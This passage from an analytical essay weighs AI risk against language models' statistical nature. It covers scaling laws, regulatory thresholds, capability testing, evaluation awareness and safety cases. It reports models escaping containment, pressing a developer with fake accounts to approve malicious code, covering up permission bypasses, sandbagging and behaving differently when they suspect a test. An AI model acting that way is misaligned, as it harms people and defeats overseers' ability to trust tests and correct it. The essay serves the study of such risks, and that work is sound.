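where N is the amount of the resource. To cut the error to a tenth, N has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/0.1), or ten billion. They compare this with Monte Carlo simulation, a standard method in physics that estimates a quantity from random samples. Its exponent is 0.5, so a tenfold improvement takes 100 times the computing, and physicists already consider that expensive. For the computing used in training, they quote an exponent of only 0.05, which raises the factor to 10²⁰.

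The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to the loss, which Coveney and Succi admit isn't the same as error. Much of the loss on ordinary text doesn't come from mistakes. Several words could reasonably follow "So long and thanks for", so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. A model can get more sums right without cutting that loss to a tenth. A modest improvement in the probability of each token can also make a whole answer much more likely to be correct, as it did in Schaeffer and colleagues' work on emergent abilities.

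They also exclude reasoning models from their analysis, and most of the leading systems are now reasoning models. In Kelly and colleagues' test, GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 5.1 per cent of single tries when it wrote an average of 14 tokens of reasoning, and on 2.2 per cent when it wrote an average of 204. Its error rate more than halved without further training, whereas under the scaling law with an exponent of 0.1, halving the error would take about 1,000 times the resources.

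Coveney and Succi doubt that agents will escape the problem, since agents are built from the same language models. But they also suggest letting the model propose ideas freely, errors included, and having other parts of the system evaluate them. Claude and the Lean proof checker worked roughly this way on the Riemann hypothesis. Coveney and Succi's argument is most persuasive where no such checker exists. A lawyer who asks a model to summarise a contract can't check the summary with Lean, and making the model ten times larger probably won't reduce its errors to a level the lawyer would accept.

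### What unreliability means for risk

If language models make errors that they can't always catch, this should reduce the danger from plans in which every step has to work and a failed attempt can't be quietly restarted. For example, a system that tried to deceive its developers for months would have to avoid giving itself away in thousands of separate conversations, and one slip might be enough for someone to notice.

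An attacker often has an easier job, because one success is enough, while the defender has to stop every attempt. Suppose an agent's attempts to break into a company's computer are independent and each has a 2 per cent chance of working. After 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98 per cent. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which attempt will work, because a successful break-in is easy to recognise.

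Retrying helps less when a model keeps failing in the same way. On Kelly and colleagues' questions, giving GPT-6.2 Astra four tries instead of one raised its chance of answering correctly at least once by only 0.1 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and less accurate model, gained 15 points. But failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on similar ones, so an attacker who varied the method or target would probably do better than one who repeated the same attempt. Defenders can also limit retries, for example by locking an account after five wrong passwords.

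Unreliability makes accidents more likely. The power company's model could read fault logs correctly for a year and then misread one when it matters. The engineers are likely to check its work less closely the more often it has been right.

Rare failures matter more when many people use a system. If a model produces a dangerous output once in a million responses, a billion responses will contain about 1,000 of them. A developer who tests the model on 10,000 responses before release has only a 1 per cent chance of seeing one. To have a 95 per cent chance, the developer would need to test about three million responses.

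Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such failures from smaller tests. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model will show a certain behaviour, such as helping to synthesise a dangerous chemical. The queries with the highest probabilities matter most, since a single query that produces the behaviour once in 100 tries adds more risk than a million queries that each produce it once in a billion. As the number of queries grows, the highest probability among them tends to rise in a regular way. The researchers extended this trend to predict what would happen with up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

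This method depends on the model being statistical, in the sense that it assigns probabilities to its outputs. A developer can measure that a response has a probability of one in a million without waiting for the model to produce it. But the accuracy of the forecasts depends on how closely the test queries match the ones people actually send, and someone deliberately searching for a harmful query won't send typical ones. The developer also has to choose which behaviours to look for, so the method is little help with surprises like the one Betley and colleagues found in models trained on insecure code.

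## Mechanism or capability as the basis of rules and safety frameworks

Before a power company connects a language model to its control software, someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, perhaps a regulator, an insurer or the company's own engineers. If a model's statistical nature ruled out serious risk, finding out how the model works would be enough to decide. In practice, lawmakers and AI companies judge risk on at least six bases, and most rules combine several.

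| Basis | What an inspector at the power company would check | Earliest time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Whether the system is a neural network, a set of hand-written rules or something else | Before training |
| Training compute | How many arithmetic operations the training takes | Before training, from the developer's plans |
| Capability | Whether the system can, for example, find and exploit a flaw in the breaker controls | After at least some training |
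| Propensity | Whether it tends to do so when nobody has asked it to | After at least some training |
| Access | Which switches, accounts and networks it can reach | When the company plans the installation |
| Context of use | Whether the circuits serve a hospital or the lights in a car park | When the company plans the installation |

Technique concerns mechanism, and training compute roughly measures how much work went into producing that mechanism. Access and context depend mostly on the company that installs the system, so the developer may know little about them.

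### The case for each approach

People who favour rules based on capability start from the harm a system could do. If a system can take over the breaker controls, the city is at risk whether the system is a transformer, Block's lookup machine or a design nobody has invented yet. Techniques also change faster than laws. A law drafted in 2015 might well have named recurrent neural networks, then a leading design for language, and so missed the transformer, which appeared two years later. The same technique can also produce systems with very different capabilities. GPT-2, which made up a president, and Claude Mythos Preview, which found the attack on HAWK, are both neural networks that assign probabilities to tokens.

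The case for basing rules on mechanism is mostly practical. Since 1967, British law has limited the amount of alcohol in a driver's blood. Lawmakers were worried about bad driving, and the limit catches some people who would have got home safely and misses others who are sober but exhausted. But the police can measure alcohol, and a driver can't dispute the reading the way he could dispute a claim that he was swerving. Similarly, a developer can establish which technique it will use, and roughly how much computing power, before it spends money on training.

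Capability has no equally settled measure. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so we can't say whether one model's improvement over the last was large or small. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Lewis's objection is a serious problem for a law that has to set a limit on general capability, but it matters less for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model can open a particular breaker.

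### The European Union's definition of AI

In 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI law that defined AI largely by technique. An annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, "statistical approaches", Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. A company that described its product as "just statistics" would therefore have supported the case that the law applied to it. The list was also very broad, since even a spreadsheet that fits a straight line to last year's sales uses a statistical approach.

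The final AI Act of 2024 dropped the list. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The system may adapt after its release, but it doesn't have to.

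The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind the courts, explain this definition element by element. Paragraph 19 ties autonomy to a system's ability to interact with its surroundings "rather than a choice of a specific technique". A few pages later, however, the Commission refers to techniques, as the 2021 approach did, to explain what "infers" means. It relies on one of the Act's recitals, which says that the techniques behind inference include machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and which excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

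The law clearly covers language models. The Commission's guidelines include "language models that learn to predict the next token in a sentence" among their examples of AI based on self-supervised learning, in which the labels come from the data itself. Sceptics offer this same description as a reason not to worry.

Paragraph 49 then excludes any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", and gives the system's performance as the reason. One example is a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. This is a test of capability, although the paragraph mentions statistics. On a literal reading, a neural network with a billion weights would be outside the law if it forecast the weather no better than last week's average. A bigram model, which chooses the next word from a table of counts, would probably be outside it too, but a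 modern chatbot would not, even though both "just predict the next word".

The guidelines are less consistent about other techniques. Paragraph 39 counts search methods among the approaches that make something AI. Paragraph 48 excludes a chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions with a formula, as long as it hasn't learned from data. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked in much the same way. Chess computers aren't dangerous, but the exclusion clearly doesn't depend on how well they play.

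The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objected to the guidelines in February 2025, soon after the Commission first published them. The July version keeps the passages it criticised. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) focuses on logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted facts about a case and turns the total into a probability, much as softmax does with two options. The Commission excludes it from the definition when people use it to speed up optimisation, partly because such methods have been used for many years. ICCL calls this reasoning "bizarre". It argues that the law covers the same method when a public body uses it to decide who is eligible for benefits, and that neither the method's age nor its performance should matter.

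ICCL is right that a simple method can do a great deal of harm. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme took people's yearly income from tax records and divided it evenly across the 26 fortnights of the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those on benefits. The government unlawfully demanded money back from more than 400,000 people on this basis.

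Under the EU's definition, Robodebt would probably not count as AI, because people wrote its rules. That doesn't make the definition wrong, since a law about AI has to stop somewhere and other laws deal with unlawful debts. But we can't judge whether a system is dangerous by whether it counts as AI. Systems that do count aren't necessarily dangerous either, and the European Commission notes that the Act places no requirements on the vast majority of them.

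Whether a system that meets the definition faces strict rules depends mostly on its context of use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so it could well cover the power company's model.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, rewrites the definition of "safety component" in Article 3 and adds two definitions for smaller companies, but leaves the definition of an AI system unchanged. A component that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a model that reads fault logs to save engineers time could still fall under the strict rules if its errors would create such a danger.

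A new annex does sort AI systems by technique, into symbolic AI, ordinary machine learning, generative AI and emerging technologies such as agents. The categories are used to specify which kinds of system an outside assessor is qualified to check, and they aren't ranked by danger. This seems sensible, since someone who can audit hand-written rules may not know how to audit a neural network.

The amendments also ban certain systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers, among others, systems that lack adequate safeguards and whose "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result. The lawmakers thus treated both mechanism and capability as evidence about what a system will produce.

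### Counting operations

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own chapter in the AI Act. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose developers must, among other things, test them for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act therefore classifies models by capability, but it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below that threshold based on other evidence, such as test results or the number of users.

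A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For each training token, a network does about one multiplication and one addition per weight to make its prediction, and about twice that much arithmetic to work out how to adjust the weights. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold. Saba cited these same operations as a reason why language models can't tell what is true. The EU counts them because models trained with more of them have usually been able to do more.

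A fixed compute threshold covers more and more models as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. They also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would cover only about 15 models a year. A moving threshold keeps a regulator's workload steady, but a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer because a rival has trained a bigger one. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities has the same weakness, since it also compares a model with the most advanced ones.

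Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because a model can then reach a given level of performance while staying below the line. The limit on alcohol has lasted since 1967 because the effect of a drink on a driver hasn't changed much, whereas the computing needed for a given performance falls as algorithms improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, quotes three estimates of how quickly it falls, which correspond to halving times of between six and eight months. At those rates, it would fall by a factor of between 11 and 25 from August 2024, when the Act entered into force, to December 2026. A performance that took 10²⁵ operations at the start would take less than 10²⁴ at the end.

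Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures on December 4, 2026 that support this concern. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. He considers training compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do, but still thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

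backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls this very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because dangerous models may soon not need a large cluster. The figure reportedly includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so leaving out the later training doesn't explain it. "Most" is still compatible with the largest Claude models having used more than 10²⁶, as a reply to the post points out, so a line at that level wouldn't necessarily miss the most powerful ones.

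### Using the loss as a limit

Kaplan was responding to a proposal to replace compute with pretraining loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wants companies to compare their models by this loss and base shared safety standards partly on it. Pachocki expresses the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In the earlier example, the average loss of 0.54 on two words of "So long and thanks for all the" gives a perplexity of about 1.7, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 1.7 equally likely words.

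Under a standard based on loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text, developers would treat a model with more caution the better it predicted. The claim that a model "only predicts the next word" would then be a reason to check how well it does so. Loss also reflects algorithmic progress, which a count of operations leaves out, because a more efficient training method lowers the loss for the same amount of computing.

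Pretraining loss, however, measures only the base model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers it an excellent research tool and good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, according to Radar Digital, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a much lower score, 137 against 149. The companies calculate the loss on different texts, so only comparisons within one company mean much for now.

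A limit on the loss could also change what developers do. Kaplan warns that they might pretrain less and use more reinforcement learning instead, which could bring its own risks. The growing tendency of o3 to follow its grader is one example of behavior that could get worse. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including what the finished model can do, how well it can escape monitoring, and how much AI development is already done by AI. Outside evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. This list is more complete, but companies can argue about every item on it, so it loses much of the appeal of a single number.

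### Capability thresholds in company frameworks and American law

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerably dangerous without strong safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with only basic technical training to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for this, it says, a company might have novices carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

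Suppose 10 per cent of the novices succeed on their own and 25 per cent with the model. The company still has to decide whether a difference of 15 percentage points crosses the threshold, because the phrase "could help" doesn't specify how large the difference must be. In May 2025 Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for such weapons, but it applied the stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule that out. Under this approach, a company has to show that a model is below the threshold before it can forgo the stricter safeguards, but a company that wrote its own threshold can also interpret it more leniently.

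In the United States, a federal export rule used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models to control, as Kumar and Manning describe, but in May 2025 the government announced that it was withdrawing the rule. California later passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which uses the same number. It defines a frontier model as one whose training, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers of such models must publish a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law therefore uses compute to determine which models it covers but lets developers set the capability thresholds.

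If Kaplan's figures are right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under this definition, including some that were the best in the world when they came out. But the law provides for a yearly review of its definitions, which will presumably have to address this.

California defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, requiring more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. One way a model can contribute is by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The legislators evidently wanted to cover a system's own actions without deciding whether software can have a motive. They only partly succeeded, because the difference between murder and manslaughter usually depends on the human killer's intent. But the same clause also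 covers cyberattacks, with no comparison to a human, and a court could apply that part to a far more destructive incident like the Mythos 5 intrusion without asking what the model believed.

### Setting a threshold for the risk itself

A capability threshold leaves out how likely the harm is. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung discuss the more direct alternative of stating how much risk is too much. Aircraft designers already work this way. They have to show that a failure likely to destroy a large airliner will happen less than about once in a billion flying hours, and they can use any design that achieves this.

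The power company could decide, for example, that the chance of its model blacking out the city must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose its engineers estimate a 1 in 100 chance that the model sends a harmful command in any year, and a 1 in 50 chance that the safety interlock, a device that blocks dangerous switching, fails to stop it. The risk is

1/100 × 1/50 = 1/5,000

which is twice the limit. If they add a second, independent interlock that fails one time in ten, the risk falls to 1 in 50,000 and the installation passes. The model is exactly as capable as before. A capability threshold would give the company no credit for the second interlock, which is a good reason to prefer a threshold for risk.

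The figure of 1 in 100 is hard to support with evidence. Aircraft engineers have decades of records on how often parts fail, but nobody has comparable records for new language models. The calculation also assumes that the two interlocks fail independently. If both rely on the same sensor, a single fault could disable them both, and the true risk could be close to the original 1 in 5,000. A company that wanted to go ahead could probably find an expert whose estimate fell below the limit.

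Koessler and colleagues accept that risk thresholds are the more principled option but think people can't yet estimate the risks reliably enough. They recommend using an acceptable level of risk to set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They also think regulators, rather than companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. Using risk to set capability thresholds seems a reasonable compromise, although the thresholds would still depend on unreliable risk estimates.

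### Power and access

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this discussion is wrong about where the danger lies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its environment. A mediocre model that controls a city's electricity supply has much more power of its own than a brilliant one that can only print advice. They argue that because people decide how much power to give a system, rules should concentrate on that decision. They recommend familiar engineering measures, such as giving software only the access it needs, adding circuit breakers that stop it automatically, and monitoring it.

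They had already argued in a 2024 essay that safety isn't a property of a model. In one of their examples, a model asked to write a persuasive email usually can't distinguish marketing from fraud, because the request doesn't include how the user will use the email. Making the model less capable of fraud would also make it worse at ordinary business letters. They would rather strengthen defences at the point of attack, such as filters on incoming email.

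Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the sceptics that a model in a data centre is not a threat just because it is clever. But their argument does not depend on the model being statistical, and it would apply equally to a machine that understood everything. They also expect companies to be careful with access for their own reasons. They argue that a system will have to prove reliable in less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones.

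The 2026 intrusions count against the idea that people decide what a system can reach. Anthropic never meant its models to reach the internet, and OpenAI's agent got out through an unknown flaw. A more capable system is better at finding such flaws, and perhaps at talking an employee into handing over a password, so access depends partly on capability. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that these were failures of containment and that the remedy is better containment. But how strong the containment has to be depends on what the system can do, so somebody has to measure its capabilities first.

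Their approach is also harder to apply to models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't know what other people will connect them to. For these models, they would rely on defences elsewhere, which may work well against spam but less well against a disease.

The power company, though, can easily follow their advice. It can let the model read the fault logs and recommend what to do, but have engineers operate the breakers. An intruder who took over the model then couldn't use it to open a breaker directly. The model could still misread a log, and a tired engineer who trusted its recommendation could open the wrong breaker and cause a blackout.

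## What capability tests miss and what knowledge of mechanism adds

A power company that keeps its engineers in charge of the breakers still needs to know whether the model could get around the engineers. To test this, a team could build a copy of the control network, give the model 300 chances to open a breaker without permission, and count the successes. One success would prove that the model can do it, but the company would learn much less from 300 failures.

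If the model had a 1 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that it would fail 300 times in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The company could therefore be fairly confident that the true chance of success is below 1 per cent. But that figure applies only to attempts made with the same instructions, tools and time limit as the team's, and an intruder may use different ones.

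### Lower and upper bounds

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything a model can do. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

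Their main example is about buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write more data into a program's memory than it has room for. On a test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of these flaws. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding (the software and tools around it) without changing its weights. The model exploited 71 per cent of the flaws on a single attempt, and all of them when it could try several times. Reading the first score as a limit would have understated the model's ability by a factor of 14 or more.

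A model can also learn from what it reads during a task. One that narrowly fails at every step of an attack may look safe, but a manual or a few worked examples in its input might supply what it lacks.

Barnett and Thiergart go a little too far when they say that failed tests provide no strong evidence that an ability is absent. Nobody seriously thinks that GPT-2 could have broken HAWK with the right prompt. If skilled testers spend months trying to get a model to do something and fail, that should count as evidence that the model lacks the ability. But it is hard to know how much weight to give that evidence, since the score of 5 per cent was no indication that 71 per cent was possible.

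The problem is easier to manage for misuse, because testers only need to find what an attacker could get the model to do. They may also have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a hostile government, and testers lose most of their advantage if someone steals the weights. When the danger comes from the system's own actions, testers have to be as good as the system itself at finding what it can do. GPT-5.4, for example, found its own way to write Brainfuck, and a test that ruled out that method would have greatly underestimated its ability.

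### Better tests, margins and repetition

The usual response to the limits of capability tests is to test more thoroughly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* recommends varying the prompts, repeating the runs and checking whether a low score reflects refusal or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) instead of a lack of ability. Developers can go further by fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task and measuring how well it then performs.

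Barnett and Thiergart accept that fine-tuning may work where people can supply examples, such as known security flaws, but object that nobody can supply examples of an undiscovered attack. This seems too pessimistic in one respect, because reinforcement learning needs only a way to check an answer, and it is often easy to check whether a break-in worked. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes, so it achieves nothing if the model never succeeds, whether because it can't or because it is holding back.

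Other methods avoid measuring the model's full ability. If a new model consistently does worse than an older one that proved safe enough to release, the developer can infer that the new one is safe enough too. This is sensible for a small model but doesn't help with the most capable one. Experts can also identify a bottleneck, such as the laboratory skills that a would-be poisoner lacks, and test whether the model removes it. This is much cheaper than simulating a whole attack, but the experts may overlook a route that avoids the bottleneck.

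Developers can also leave a margin by testing for a precursor, an easier ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. For example, drawing an accurate map of a control network could be a precursor to taking it over. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the gap between the two abilities may be smaller than expected, or that a single improvement could produce both at once. Scaffolding alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score fourteenfold, so a wide enough margin for that model would have had to allow for that rise.

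Repeating the tests helps with gradual change, and is worth doing even when the model stays the same, because people keep finding better ways to use it. But a developer's staff may use a model widely before the final tests, and Barnett and Thiergart worry that a sufficiently capable and badly behaved model could do damage during that period.

### The gap between test results and real use

Tests can also mislead when nobody is hiding anything. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform before release and how they perform in the world. Some tests overstate ability, since models can often use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions correctly. Others miss problems. In one study, researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such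 as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

Safeguards can fail just as unexpectedly. A model that refuses a harmful request may answer it when the user rephrases it in the past tense, and testers can't try every rewording. Bengio and colleagues say that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. They attribute this partly to the training objective, because predicting the next word only partly matches the developers' goal of a product that gives accurate and helpful answers.

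Outside testers have less information than the developer. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests over ten working days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. For the next model, Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote that it was uncertain but thought full automation of AI research unlikely. That wording is appropriate, because ten days of failed attempts would not justify ruling it out.

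### When a model suspects a test

Tests of propensity are also less informative if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Good behaviour in the test is then weak evidence of how the model will behave after release, just as a driver's speed near a police car is weak evidence of how fast he usually drives.

Imagine that a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has a harmful tendency. If a model with that tendency would reveal it in testing 90 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1 per cent:

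(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

If the model recognises most of the tests and would show the tendency only 10 per cent of the time, the same clean result lowers the probability that it has the tendency only to about 9 per cent, so the developer learns almost nothing.

This is already a practical problem. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use. Monitoring a model after release could catch some of what the tests miss, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

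Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, and experts can disagree about whether it has. During a security test by the institute in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later experiments, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they did so because they were better trained or because they recognised the test.

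Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating harmful actions in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because that reasoning may be an excuse.

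### Evidence from inside the model

A model's internal activity might show whether it is behaving well only because it has recognised a test, even if its behaviour can't. Anthropic now includes evidence from internal activity in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has a section on "white-box" analysis, which examines a model's internals as well as its outputs.

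The researchers used features, the readable patterns of activity that also revealed how Claude plans rhymes. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a reader's summary of this work, some features corresponded to "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The researchers estimated which features influenced the output in cases where early versions of the model had covered up actions such as getting around a permissions restriction. *Overview*, from the same set of notes, says that in about 29 per cent of audit transcripts they found internal signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested. (An audit is a large set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.) A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning would miss any suspicion the model did not write down.

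The researchers also suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness and checked whether its behaviour changed, as Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. If a model behaves worse after this, its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. Testers can't learn this just by making their tests more realistic, because they can't be sure that the model has been fooled.

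For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that test awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because the 43 per cent figure doesn't show whether the model became more cautious or more reckless when it suspected a test. Added caution would make the model look safer than it is, while recklessness, if the model thought nothing real was at stake, might make it look more dangerous.

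Internal evidence also calls for caution. Bengio and colleagues warn that interpretability methods rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. A feature that researchers call "avoiding suspicion" may also respond to other things, and suppressing it may change more than they intended. More importantly, these methods have the same asymmetry as behavioural tests. Finding a pattern linked to deception is evidence of a problem, but failing to find one could mean that researchers looked in the wrong place.

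In its April system card, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by essentially every available measure, but added that its methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced systems. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company therefore changed its assessment because of what its models had done to real systems, not because of anything its researchers had found inside the models.

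### Safety cases

A developer has to combine all these kinds of partial evidence into a decision. One method is the safety case, which other industries have used for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe enough. The reader should assume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

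A safety case has a scope, which defines the system and how people will use it, and an objective, which sets how safe the system must be. In one of Buhl and colleagues' illustrations, the objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The rest of the safety case consists of arguments that the system meets the objective, with evidence for each step.

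For current models, the natural safety argument is an argument from inability, which holds that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The developer lists the abilities a catastrophe would require and presents test results to show that the model lacks them. But test results give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and the argument needs an upper bound. Buhl and colleagues deal with this partly by giving the safety case an expiry date. Their example allows for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding, and some further training, after which the developer has to write a new case.

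Anthropic makes an argument of this kind about weapons. It accepts that its recent models could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it relies on safeguards to prevent that. It denies that they could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon, though for Mythos 5.1 it holds this view "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explains that the model had not improved on several weaknesses the company considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Describing the weaknesses is better than only reporting a low score, because other experts can examine them and judge whether a person working with the model could make up for them.

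Once a model is capable of serious harm, its developer can no longer argue from inability and has to argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model won't use its abilities harmfully. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment across most situations is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that other measures would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the judgement that it doesn't exist, and the report's listed limitations include the possibility that test awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

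Safety engineers have criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished, and amount to a claim that it is safe because nobody could find anything wrong with it. The paper argues that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Aircraft tests, such as simulated collisions with birds, are one step in a longer argument. Without the earlier steps, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made.

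### What nuclear engineers know

Collman, Rogero and Brewer compare AI companies with the nuclear industry in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay from a MIRI series in which authors speak only for themselves. They write that the law requires nuclear operators to understand a plant's mechanisms so deeply, and to have so many backup measures, that operators can often recover even from several unprecedented failures at once. In their view, AI companies mostly guard against the dangers they have thought of and don't allow for having missed something.

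Knowledge of mechanism can provide an upper bound, as it does for some nuclear reactors. The chain reaction in most reactors depends on water, which slows neutrons down enough for them to split more uranium. If the reactor overheats and the water boils away, fewer neutrons slow down and the reaction dies out. Engineers can work this out before anyone overheats a reactor, and it remains true in emergencies they haven't rehearsed. At Chernobyl, graphite slowed the neutrons and the water mostly absorbed them, so boiling made the reaction speed up. An engineer could use the same kind of knowledge to predict that this design can run away.

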